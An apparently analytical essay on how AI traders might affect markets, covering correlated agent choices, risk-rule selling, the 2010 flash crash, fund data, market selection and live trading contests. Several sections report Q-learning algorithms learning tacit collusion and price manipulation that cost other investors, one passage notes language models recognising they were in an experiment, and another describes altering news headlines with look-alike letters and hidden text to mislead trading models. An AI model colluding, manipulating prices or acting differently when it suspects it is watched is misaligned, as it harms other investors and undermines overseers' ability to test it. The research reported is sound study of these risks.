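Copies of one model given the same instructions do not always make the same choice. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, AI investors face a problem resembling a bank run. Fifty investors each own one share of a fund, and 30 of them may withdraw early and receive 1. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays them. Investors who stay receive an equal part of what is left, multiplied by 2θ, where θ, from 0 to 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments.

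Withdrawing is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do. For example, when θ is 0.6 and all 30 investors stay, each receives 1.20, which is better than withdrawing. But if the other 29 withdraw, the last investor receives only about 0.79 by staying and does better by withdrawing too.

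One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which an algorithm keeps a running score for each action. After 500,000 rounds of practice, all 30 investors withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher.

Thirty runs of the language model DeepSeek R1 instead split between staying and withdrawing, although Anand and colleagues gave them identical instructions and set randomness to the minimum. Some runs predicted that the others would stay, so they stayed too, while others allowed for the worst case and withdrew. When there is no obvious answer, a tiny difference in how a run begins can apparently change its reasoning. Using the same model therefore doesn't guarantee that traders' decisions will have a correlation near 1, although R1 dates from 2025 and a newer model might give the same answer in every run.

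The Q-learning investors' coordination became harmful when Anand and colleagues changed θ from the size of the fund's return to the chance of receiving a return at all. The average payoff was the same, and R1's choices barely changed. But the Q-learning investors withdrew until θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying was better. They all made the same mistake, each learning from its own losses. Each default lowered an investor's score for staying, and once that score fell below its score for withdrawing, the investor rarely tried staying again and never discovered that it usually paid.

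### When forced selling coincides

Fund runs and wider market crashes both depend on investors leaving together. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage portfolios for many clients, using the real returns of 20 large American companies as the starting point for prices. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli set the correlations between their opinions to match measurements of real models.

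In September 2026 one provider had 80.5 per cent of chatbot use, so two users chosen at random would have about a 66 per cent chance of sharing a provider. Kohli assumed that 40 per cent of the variation in agents' opinions came from clients' own circumstances and that 48 per cent of the rest was common to all models. The correlation between two agents' opinions is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or 0.49. However many clients there are, their agents are equivalent to about two investors with independent opinions. If no two clients shared a provider, that number would rise only to 3.5.

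These shared opinions caused crowding in particular shares but little market-wide selling, because an agent that sold one company's shares usually bought another's. Market-wide selling came mainly from automatic risk rules. Half the agents had a rule to reduce their holdings when volatility rose above a target, and 30 per cent had a rule to halve their holdings after a 15 per cent loss. All the agents estimated volatility from the same prices, so a sudden market fall triggered many of the rules at once.

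When agents managed 5 per cent of the market, their trading lowered the index by at least 1.4 per cent in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. That was nearly twice the effect of older robo-advisers that had the same opinions but checked clients monthly on staggered dates. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10 per cent of the market, the market fell 8.6 percentage points further. In the replay of the slower 2008 crash, the market's lowest point was slightly higher than it was without the agents, because they sold early and began buying again before prices hit bottom.

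| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the worst market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable effect |
| Much more personal advice | +6% |
| Random noise added to agents' opinions | Up to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A daily cap on agents' trading after it passes a threshold | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% |
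| Slower trades, capped trading and different settings together | −63% |

The three successful changes, used together, had no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings worked best against volatility rules, while slower selling worked best against rules that respond to losses. Having several providers did help when one provider's model went wrong. A burst of false pessimism lowered the index by 1.05 per cent when it affected the dominant provider's model, and by 0.19 per cent when it affected the model of one of ten equal providers.

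Forced selling triggered surprisingly little further selling in the simulation. Even in an extreme case where every agent used risk rules and prices did not become harder to move as selling grew, Kohli estimated that feedback would add only about 6 per cent to the first fall in prices (a loop gain of 0.06). Most of the damage came from many agents selling at once in response to the same shock.

Kohli's finding that model choice barely affects market-wide selling depends on keeping opinions separate from risk rules. If millions of clients asked the same chatbot whether to sell all their shares, a shared answer could cause a market-wide sale. The simulation also has no rival traders, who might buy cheaply from the agents or sell ahead of them, so the real effect could be smaller or larger.

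### The 2010 flash crash

Older trading programs have caused trouble by reacting to the same signals. On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staff of two American regulators.

Markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe when one firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500. Chilton (2010) put their value at over $4 billion in *Crash Cart*, a regulator's statement. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, a program with this rule would increase its sales from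 900 to 2,700 a minute.

High volume normally suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders passing contracts back and forth. Their programs buy and sell within seconds. In one 14-second period, these traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, while adding only about 200 to their own holdings. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes these figures from the official report. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the business. Chilton himself said there was no single culprit.

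*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites the crash as an example of algorithms with similar rules of thumb acting together. In the official account, however, the seller's program and the high-frequency programs followed different rules, and the trading volume from one could speed up the other. The crash is therefore a better precedent for Kohli's warning about automatic rules than for model monoculture. A price limit on the seller's program might have helped more than a greater variety of programs.

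### What funds' filings show

Data from real funds so far offer little support for the idea that AI makes investors trade alike. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, compared American hedge funds that described using AI to predict prices and choose trades with those that did not. The average correlation between two AI funds' returns was 0.021, versus 0.124 for other funds, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026).

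The abstract of the paper's August 2025 version reported the opposite, that AI funds' returns moved together more than other funds' did. This reversal between drafts is a reason to treat the finding with caution. The AI funds also held only about $12 billion in 2024, and the paper's data, which cover 2005 to 2024, mostly reflect older forms of machine learning, not language-model agents.

Meng and Chen (2026) examined a wider range of funds in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*. They classified the public brochures of 1,067 investment advisers by whether they mentioned using AI in investment research or decisions. They then compared 601 funds whose advisers disclosed AI with 1,422 whose advisers apparently did not, adjusting for fund size and shared stock holdings. The disclosing funds' returns moved together slightly less, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

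Meng and Chen also looked for funds selling the same stocks during the market turmoil of March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025. On average, the share of a disclosing fund's group that sold the stocks the fund owned was larger by 1.6, 4.1 and 3.3 percentage points respectively. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 6 points or more, so it cannot rule out a moderate tendency to sell together.

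In a separate part of the study, Meng and Chen followed 1,556 investment managers from 2013 to 2025 and measured how similar their portfolios were after subtracting a benchmark. Similarity rose 228 per cent when the benchmark was all the managers' combined holdings, but only 28 per cent when it was the average manager's portfolio. Much of the increase involved the ten largest stocks. Growing similarity can easily mislead, because managers can come to look alike simply because the same few companies have become much larger.

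Disclosure is a poor measure of AI use. The brochures describe advisers' current practices but not when they began using AI, so Meng and Chen may have counted an adviser that adopted it in 2024 as a user during the turmoil of 2020. Advisers may also mention AI to attract clients when it has little effect on their decisions, or leave out a model they rely on every day. These errors tend to hide any real difference between users and non-users, because each group contains some of both. Few advisers disclose which model they use or what it does, though a tool that summarises reports could have a very different effect from one that chooses trades.

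Even the wording of the brochures is hard to classify. When Meng and Chen applied the same rule with another language model, Qwen3-235B, it added 47 advisers to the list of AI users and dropped 71 of the original ones. With the new labels, the disclosing funds' returns moved together significantly less than other funds' returns.

Meng and Chen want supervisors to record when firms start using a model, which version and data they use, which decisions it affects and when people overrule it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that vendors can update a hosted model without the firm changing anything, so keeping these records accurate would take continuous work. Anand and colleagues also want regulators to record the type of AI. In their experiment, a regulator who knew only that the investors used AI could not have predicted whether all of them would withdraw from the fund or only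 some would.

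## Collusion and manipulation learned by trading algorithms

In the fund-withdrawal experiment, Q-learning investors learned a shared habit of withdrawing too readily, which lost them money. Traders that learn the same way can also settle on a profitable shared habit. In the market simulated in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), algorithms earned more by trading less than they would under competition. In a later paper, the same three economists simulated algorithms that drive prices away from fundamental value and profit from the investors who follow.

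### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning algorithm works from a table. Each row is a situation the algorithm can be in and each column is an action. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates how much profit the action will bring in that situation, now and later. After every trade, the algorithm revises the one entry it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

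The forgetting rate, α, sets how much the latest experience counts. The discount factor, ρ, is slightly below 1, so profit tomorrow counts a little less than profit today.

Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95, and the entry for "buy 4 shares after a moderate price" is 100. The algorithm buys 4 shares, earns 8, and reaches a situation whose best entry is 90. The experience is worth 8 + 0.95 × 90, or 93.5. The entry therefore falls to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 93.5, or 99.35, and the other entries don't change.

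Most of the time the algorithm takes the action with the highest entry in its row. Sometimes it picks at random to learn about the alternatives, and it does this less often as training goes on. The table contains nothing about rivals or how the market works. But because of the last term in the rule, an action that earned well at the time can still lose value if it leads to a bad situation, and some of the collusion depends on this.

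### The market and the two benchmarks

Dou and colleagues started from a standard model of informed trading that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period, traders buy and sell a new asset that pays out its value at the end of the period, like an option on its last day.

Two AI speculators know exactly what the asset will pay. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Information-insensitive investors know only the average value of such assets, so they buy when the price is below that average and sell when it is above. They could be pension funds hedging a risk, or private investors who trade on price charts. A market maker takes the other side of any leftover orders. It sets the price mainly to keep its own holdings small and, to a lesser extent, to keep the price close to the asset's value.

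The speculators' problem is price impact. Suppose assets like this one are worth 100 on average, this one will pay 112, and each share the speculators buy raises its price by 1.

| Shares bought by A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (competition) | 108 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 and 3 (cartel) | 106 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 and 3 (A trades more than agreed) | 107 | 20 | 15 |

The first row is the competitive benchmark, because neither trader can gain by changing its order alone. The second is the cartel benchmark, the most they can earn together. Each trader in a cartel is tempted to buy more, as A does in the third row, but if both do, they earn 16 again.

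The researchers scored profits from 0 (competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, two algorithms averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, although they could not communicate and each maximised only its own profit.

That score meant profits only about 10 per cent above the competitive level, because two traders have little to gain from colluding. In the example, a perfect cartel of two earns 18 each instead of 16, a gain of 12.5 per cent, so a score of 0.75 corresponds to 17.5. The potential gain grows with the number of traders, and nine competitors in the example would earn about 13 between them, compared with 36 for a cartel. But collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group, and in the low-noise market the score declined as the number of traders rose beyond about four.

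### Punishing a rival with no idea of a rival

When noise is low, the price reveals roughly how much the speculators traded. The algorithms learned to hold back as long as the last price was moderate and to trade aggressively after it moved too far, which economists call a price-trigger strategy. It deters cheating because a trader that buys too much today pushes up the price and faces fierce competition tomorrow.

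Nothing in the table represents cheating or deterrence, so the pattern must come from the update rule. Early in training, both algorithms act mostly at random, and trading aggressively looks best in every situation. As random choices become rare, both trade aggressively, which moves prices a long way and makes profits poor. This lowers the entry for trading aggressively after a large price move.

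Trading aggressively after a moderate price leads straight back to this unprofitable situation, so the entry for doing so falls too. It eventually drops below the entry for holding back, which has barely changed because the algorithm has rarely held back. Both algorithms then start to hold back after moderate prices, which raises their profits and, with them, the entry for holding back. After a large price move, however, trading aggressively still has the highest entry in its row, left over from the competitive phase, so the algorithms still respond to large moves by trading aggressively, and this works as the punishment.

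To check this, Dou and colleagues disturbed markets after training had finished. They added a surprise order from the noise traders that moved the price as if a speculator had overtraded. An order 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual size had no effect. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all set off similarly aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker response in the period after that. In another test, the researchers forced one speculator to overtrade for a single period. It earned more at first, but then both speculators traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

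When the algorithms could not use the last period's price, the score fell to zero. This is the best evidence that the extra profit in this market depended on watching the price.

Price-trigger strategies work only when there is very little random trading. With the paper's settings, a speculator's typical order is around 100 units, while the random orders in the main low-noise test are typically about 0.1. These strategies were the main route to collusion only while random orders stayed below about 3. They also required many information-insensitive investors. Without those investors, the market maker pays more attention to what the orders reveal about the asset's value, so the speculators have to trade cautiously to protect their information, and noise dominates the price. In most real markets, I expect everyone else's orders to outweigh those of any two funds.

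### Caution learned from bad luck

When noise is high, the algorithms can infer little from the price about what a rival did, so they do not learn to punish rivals. They still earn more than they would if they competed, because chance losses lead them to avoid large orders.

Suppose random orders can move the price by 10 in either direction. That changes the profit on 3 shares by 30 and the profit on 4 shares by 40, so larger orders produce more extreme results. If a large order happens to do very well, its entry jumps, the algorithm keeps choosing it, and later results bring the entry back down to a realistic level. If it happens to do very badly, the algorithm stops choosing it, much as the Q-learning investors stopped choosing to stay in the fund, so its entry stays too low. Over time, the algorithm stops making aggressive trades, even when they would have been profitable on average. Dou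 and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategy.

The same forced-overtrading test gave a different result in the noisy market. The other speculator did not react. The one forced to overtrade earned more for a period but still went back to trading cautiously.

The results depend heavily on the forgetting rate, α. With α at 0.01, the study's usual setting, an entry's most recent 69 updates carry half the weight. With α at 0.1, the last seven do, so a short run of bad luck can badly distort an entry. In the noisy market, scores were 0.8 to 0.9 at the highest forgetting rates and only 0.1 to 0.2 at the lowest, so an algorithm that remembered more of its experience would mostly compete.

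The speculators' profits were almost the same in quiet and noisy markets, but different people paid for them.

| Market | Each AI speculator | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| High noise | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Very high noise | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Collusion adds only a few units to these losses, most of which would occur under competition too because only the speculators know the asset's value.

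Both routes make prices less informative. In the share example, competition brings the price to 108 when the asset is worth 112, an error of 4. At a score of 0.75, the traders buy 3.5 shares each and the price reaches only 107, an error of 5. Liquidity also falls, in the sense that the market maker has to absorb a larger position after a random order of a given size.

These algorithms profit by moving prices less than competing traders would. If real AI traders behaved this way, they would slightly weaken the effect of trading on prices in the proposed feedback loop.

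### Buying ahead of the crowd

Manipulation would strengthen that link, and the theory behind it is much older than AI trading. Milton Friedman is usually credited with the influential argument that speculators who destabilise prices must be buying high and selling low, and so lose money. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1987) quoted it in an early paper on investors who trade for reasons unrelated to value.

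De Long, Shleifer and colleagues gave their answer in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990). It relies on positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Suppose good news raises a share's value from 100 to 104. Speculators would stop buying at 104 if they expected no one to follow them, but if they know that a rise today will bring in buyers tomorrow, they may push the price to 108. The positive-feedback investors then push it to 112, the speculators sell to them, and the price eventually falls back to 104. The speculators have destabilised the price and profited at the other investors' expense.

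Adding more rational speculators to this market can make prices more volatile, contrary to the older argument that they stabilise prices. This doesn't require collusion, because each speculator gains by buying early whatever the others do. However, the result depends on the details of the market. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) extended the model with more trading dates and an extra piece of news. In that version, prices could overreact, underreact or move in the wrong direction, and speculation was sometimes stabilising.

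### Algorithms that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few large AI speculators, positive-feedback investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs who bet against mispricing but have limited means to do so. The speculators buy heavily together, pushing the price above fundamental value. The positive-feedback investors then buy, and the speculators sell together. The same scheme can work in reverse, with the speculators pushing the price too low.

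This is harder to sustain than simply holding back. Once the price is far above value, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others do, and if they all expect this, the plan can collapse before it starts. Punishment is also weak when no large bubble forms, presumably because a trader that failed to join in then has little future profit to lose.

The algorithms in the first paper only react to past results. Those in the second use a form of Q-learning with planning, which helps them anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. The planning version amplified a genuine rise in value, then let the price come back down as the speculators sold. The purely reactive version did not produce this price path, according to Goldstein in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank. The planning version's rules resemble the earlier price triggers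 but are more complex, and the speculators again could not communicate.

The result holds when feedback trading is strong, so whether it applies to a real market depends largely on how much money there follows trends. Some human traders follow trends, and AI agents might too, as the language models did in Ouyang and Sui's simulated market. One group of AI systems could then profit from another, although none of these studies tested the two groups together.

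The 1990 theory did not include coordination among a few traders large enough to move the price themselves. Such coordination could make a bubble bigger and its end more abrupt. But the followers could already be exploited in the 1990 theory, so regulators already had reason to worry about destabilising speculation.

Coordination can also be useful. An arbitrageur who bets against a bubble alone may run out of money before others join in, so bubbles can survive because sensible traders fail to act together. A related model by the same three economists is summarised in the programme for the Association of Financial Economists' *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026). In it, AI arbitrageurs learned either to correct mispricing together or to ride the bubble and then sell, depending on the market.

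### Is it collusion?

The Bloomberg Law story *Wharton Experiment Finds ‘Dumb’ AI Bots Collude to Rig Markets* (2025) described the first paper's algorithms as forming "price-fixing cartels". Six days later, in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the paper's use of the word "collusion", forms of which he counted 322 times. He wrote that to collude is to have a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet the paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent.

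Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if together they earn more than they would by competing, and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by abandoning the shared behaviour. Economists have long used "tacit collusion" in a similar sense.

Brown's objection is much stronger for the noisy market than for the quiet one. In the quiet market, each algorithm's restraint depends on what happened after the last large price move, and the extra profit disappears if the algorithms cannot see past prices, so they work like a cartel whatever we call them. In the noisy market, the algorithms ignore one another. Two people who had separately lost money on large bets and become cautious would meet the same definition, and few people would call them a cartel.

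The choice of word doesn't change what other investors lose. It matters more to the law, which has traditionally looked for communication or intent.

### From the simulation to a real market

The trading algorithms in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down. If each period were one second of the American trading day, that would take about 3.5 to 8,500 years. In a discussion of the paper, Yang asked whether anyone would train an algorithm for that long, and whether a real market would supply enough observations before conditions changed.

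A firm could do most of this training in a simulation, as the researchers did. But the paper's two speculators learn together, each adjusting to the other over millions of rounds, while a firm training in private would have to guess how its rivals' algorithms behave. It could guess better if all the firms had bought similar software, and the main experiments give both speculators the same algorithm and settings. Collusion survived when the researchers gave them different forgetting rates, so the software need not be identical, but both speculators still used versions of one simple method and had trained together.

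The low-noise profits depend more on the algorithms' settings than Dou and colleagues suggest when they call them robustly high. Their chart covers 16 combinations of forgetting rate and speed of exploration, and 11 of them scored 0.4 or less. With two traders, a score of 0.4 means profits about 5 per cent above the competitive level. The main result of 0.75 is near the top of the range.

The effect of more advanced algorithms is harder to predict. Giving the speculators a longer memory of prices and orders strengthened the price-trigger strategy, so the main experiment may understate that risk because its algorithms were simple. Better learning from noisy results has the opposite effect, because it removes the mistaken caution. Dou and colleagues reply that traders may avoid such improvements. When the algorithms could set their own forgetting rates, both tended to choose high ones, which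 kept profits up. However, a trader facing a crude rival could earn more by upgrading alone, and engineers at a real firm, who are paid to beat competitors, would do so.

Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, tested deep reinforcement learning, a more advanced method that replaces the table with a neural network. Their market had realistic patterns in returns, and the traders' own orders moved prices. The AI traders behaved broadly as a fully informed rational trader would, though in some conditions to a smaller degree. AI can therefore trade skilfully in a realistic market without the exact table Dou and colleagues used, but this does not show that such traders would collude.

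Yang also saw some good news in the first paper, because the algorithms behaved much as economic theory predicts for rational traders. This suggests that policies based on that theory would still largely work. He pointed to other studies in which Q-learning traders preferred safe choices. That caution reduces competition in one market, but in his own work on currency crises it prevented crises by making speculators less likely to attack a currency.

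Goldstein argues that the findings should carry over to real markets unusually well. People may change their behavior because they know they are in a laboratory, but algorithms do not. He adds that experiments on algorithms are easy to repeat, while mathematical analysis of several learning algorithms at once is intractable.

This answers only part of the concern. A Q-learning table placed in the same market would behave the same way, but a real market has different noise, different rivals and changing conditions, and the paper's results vary with all of these. The argument is also weaker for language models, because several of those in the Hommes experiments identified the original study from its instructions. An AI system may therefore sometimes detect that it is in a laboratory.

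There is little evidence of collusion by trading algorithms outside the laboratory. Dou and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations in which pricing algorithms appear to have weakened competition, but petrol stations display their prices, so they can watch their rivals far more easily than anonymous traders can. According to a November 2023 summary still on the Wharton School's *Winston Wei Dou* page, there was no evidence yet of AI collusion hurting financial markets. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they could easily miss such collusion. In slides for a central bank, Goldstein (2026) adds that early theoretical work suggests human traders may still have an advantage over AI in many cases, partly because people can have information that prices don't yet reflect.

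## Whether trading profits buy a growing share of the market

Algorithms may be able to earn extra profits by colluding or by riding bubbles, but those profits increase their power to move prices only if they stay in the trading account. According to an old argument in economics, people who forecast well win money from people who forecast badly, so good forecasters eventually own most of the wealth and their opinions set prices. By this reasoning, if AI systems forecast best, their owners would come to dominate the market.

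### How accurate forecasters gain wealth

Economists call this process market selection. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) illustrates it with traders who bet repeatedly on whether event A or B will happen. One security pays 1 if A happens and another pays 1 if B happens. Each trader divides her money according to her beliefs, so someone who thinks A has a 60 per cent chance puts 60 per cent of her money on it. The price of the A security then equals the average probability that traders assign to A, weighted by their wealth.

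Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance in every round. Clara knows this, Dan thinks the chance is 50 per cent, and each starts with 100. The A security costs 0.55. If A happens, Clara ends the round with 60 ÷ 0.55, or 109, and Dan with 91. If B happens, Clara ends with 89 and Dan with 111.

Clara loses money to Dan in two rounds out of five, but over many rounds her wealth grows about 2 per cent a round faster than his. After about 110 rounds she typically holds 90 per cent of the money, and the price is 0.59. Reaching that share takes about five months with one bet per trading day, and more than a century with one bet a year. An AI trader that can make many small, unrelated bets would therefore gain wealth much faster than an equally accurate trader who makes only a few.

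Blume and Easley point out that money moves between these traders exactly as a careful statistician would shift her confidence between rival theories as evidence came in. In this example, the market cannot do better than its best-informed trader. If nobody has the right forecast, the trader with the closest one takes over the market and the price settles at the wrong level. Alvaro Sandroni had already shown in 2000 that accurate forecasters also drive out equally patient but inaccurate ones in a much more general economy.

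As Clara's share of the money grows, her expected gain falls from about 1 per cent per round at the start to 0.04 per cent once she holds 90 per cent of the money, because by then her own belief largely sets the price.

### When accuracy is not enough

Clara wins only if she leaves her money in the market. Suppose she spends 5 per cent of her wealth each round, while Dan spends 2 per cent. Dan's lower spending outweighs Clara's better forecasts, so he ends up with nearly all the money and the price settles at his mistaken 0.50. A trading firm that pays its profits to its partners is in Clara's position. An AI system could be too, because even though it has no living expenses, its owner decides what happens to the profits.

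Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that selection can also fail when traders have no way to bet on some of the things they disagree about. Memecoins are a plausible example. If nobody will lend out a token for short selling, a trader who knows it is worthless can keep her money by staying away, but she can't profit from the traders who believe in it.

Attitudes to risk also affect who gains wealth. Someone with accurate beliefs but a strong dislike of losses may keep most of her money in the bank, while a moderate optimist buys shares and gets richer because shares usually earn more. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and two colleagues argued in 1991 that irrational traders could survive in this way. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2004), Kogan, Ross and colleagues agreed that such traders sometimes survive, but rejected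 the 1991 paper's assumption that a trader with very little money has no effect on prices.

Their counterexample is an economy with a safe bond and one share, which pays an uncertain dividend between 0 and 1. At first the share costs half as much as the bond. A newcomer with little money then buys claims that pay mostly when the dividend is tiny. The total payout in those disasters is so small that he can afford almost all of it. Everyone else now faces near-ruin if a disaster comes, so they value the bond much more highly and will pay only half as much for the share. By their formula, a newcomer can do this with 0.3 per cent of total wealth.

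Real markets offer only some of these claims, such as options that pay after a crash, so effects this large are unlikely. But the example shows that wealth is an unreliable measure of influence over prices. Kogan, Ross and colleagues later found that a trader's effect on prices depends on how much traders' shares of total consumption fluctuate, not on how large those shares are.

### Why strategies run out of room

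The traders in these models ignore their own price impact, which a large fund cannot do. Suppose a fund manages W billion dollars and its yearly profit, also in billions, is

0.20W − 0.02W^1.5

The first term is what the strategy would earn if the fund's orders never moved prices, and the second is the cost of moving them. The power of 1.5 reflects a common finding that the cost per dollar traded grows roughly with the square root of the order's size.

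| Money managed | Yearly profit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.18 billion | 18% |
| $10 billion | $1.37 billion | 13.7% |
| $25 billion | $2.50 billion | 10% |
| $44 billion | $2.96 billion | 6.7% |
| $64 billion | $2.56 billion | 4% |
| $100 billion | 0 | 0% |

An extra dollar adds 0.20 − 0.03√W to the yearly profit. This falls to zero when W is about 44, where profit peaks at about $3 billion. If the owner can earn 5 per cent elsewhere, she should stop at $25 billion, because beyond that size an extra dollar in the fund earns less than 5 per cent. At $25 billion, a fund 10 per cent larger would make only about 5 per cent more profit, so this link in the feedback loop has a strength of about 0.5. Growth is also slow, since a fund that starts with $1 billion and reinvests all its profit takes about 30 years to reach the peak.

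Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades by computer model, accepted such a limit. Its Medallion fund earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. At that rate, $10 billion would grow to more than $1.5 trillion in ten years and to more than the value of all the world's listed shares in twenty. Renaissance instead kept the fund at around $10 billion and paid out the profits, mostly to its own staff.

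Gufler and colleagues measured the same squeeze in their simulated market. Each AI trader divided its money between a safe asset and one of ten large American shares. It trained for 48,500 periods and then traded on new data. The researchers compared it with the best policy for a trader who knows exactly how the market works.

| AI traders | Their combined money, as a share of the company's market value | Best policy, return per period | AI traders, return per period |
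|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | about 0 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | −1.8% |

Even traders following the best policy earned much less when they had more money and more rivals, because their own trades removed the patterns they were exploiting. The AI traders fell further behind. Five of them with 10 per cent of the company's value underestimated how far their combined orders moved the price and lost money, although they could have held the safe asset.

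Gufler and colleagues emphasise that the traders interfered with each other's learning. Each one experimented with random trades during practice, which made prices noisier for the rest. Their own breakdown points to a bigger problem, though. In the worst case, this noise accounted for about 1 percentage point of the 3-point shortfall. Another 2.9 points came from the AI traders' failure to find the best response to rivals that had stopped experimenting. (The two add up to more than 3 because a perfect trader could have profited from the other traders' mistakes.)

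A firm with many strategies can keep growing when one of them reaches its limit. Jane Street, a private trading firm that relies heavily on software, nearly doubled its net trading revenue from $10.6 billion in 2023 to $20.5 billion in 2024, and it keeps much of its profit as trading capital. This makes it a better example than Medallion of profits funding more trading. AI might speed up this growth by inventing unrelated strategies faster than people can. However, a trader can beat the market only if other investors trail it by the same total amount, and those investors can stop supplying the gains by buying and holding index funds.

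### How quickly rivals catch up

A strategy also loses value when other people copy it. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff published a study of 97 ways of predicting American share returns that had appeared in academic papers. After each paper's data ended but before it was published, average returns were 26 per cent lower than in the original data. After publication, they were 58 per cent lower than in the original data.

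The first drop mostly reflects luck in the original results, because few investors could have read the papers yet. The further drop is more likely to come from investors trading on them. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller later examined 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States, so copying the published strategies seems to take time and money that investors don't spend in every market.

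Predictions from language models may lose their value to traders faster. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, then simulated trades based on its answers. They measured the results with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest on a safe asset, divided by how much returns vary. A ratio of 1 over many years is very good. The simulated trades' ratio fell from about 6.5 in late 2021 to about 1.2 in early 2024, before trading costs. Other traders copying the method with ChatGPT cannot explain the whole decline, because the ratio had already dropped sharply in 2022 and the public could not use ChatGPT until that November.

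High-frequency traders have faced competition for longer. The research firm Tabb Group estimated that their revenue from trading American shares fell from about $7 billion in 2009 to less than $1 billion in 2017, while they still handled roughly half of all trading. AI traders could also keep a large share of trading while their profits shrink, if competing firms can rent equally good models. A firm with a better private model could keep its advantage for longer.

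### Live tests

Historical tests are a poor guide to what AI traders can earn, because a model trained in 2025 may remember which shares did well in 2024. *Profit Mirage*, a study cited in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, found that the Sharpe ratios of language-model traders fell by 51 to 62 per cent when they were tested on data from after their training period. Only 50 of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues reviewed had a reported test design that properly separated earlier from later data.

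The survey also describes a model that used only text published before each trading date. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without that restriction, so at least half of their apparent skill was probably real.

In Alpha Arena, the best-known test with real money, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade crypto derivatives, with borrowing allowed, from 17 October to 3 November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost between 31 and 63 per cent. The six accounts together fell from $60,000 to about $43,000, while Bitcoin ended the period close to where it began. Gemini made more than 200 trades and paid roughly $1,300 in fees, or 13 per cent of its starting money.

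In a two-week follow-up contest with American shares, an experimental version of Grok gained about 12 per cent and was the only model to make money overall. Qwen, which had won the first contest, lost money.

Neither contest lasted long enough to distinguish skill from luck. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years before her average return is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. To reach that threshold in 17 days, she would need a ratio above 9. LiveTradeBench, a 2025 test with simulated money, ran for 50 days and included 21 models. The models people preferred as chatbots did not reliably earn more. Models have improved greatly since these tests, but a few good weeks from a newer one would be equally weak evidence of skill.

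Rivals can also attack an agent that trades on news by manipulating what it reads, and they have more to gain when the agent manages more money. In another experiment described in the survey, researchers used look-alike letters and hidden text to alter the headlines that trading models read on a single day. This lowered annual returns by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and by 17.7 points in the worst case.

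### How much trading AI agents do

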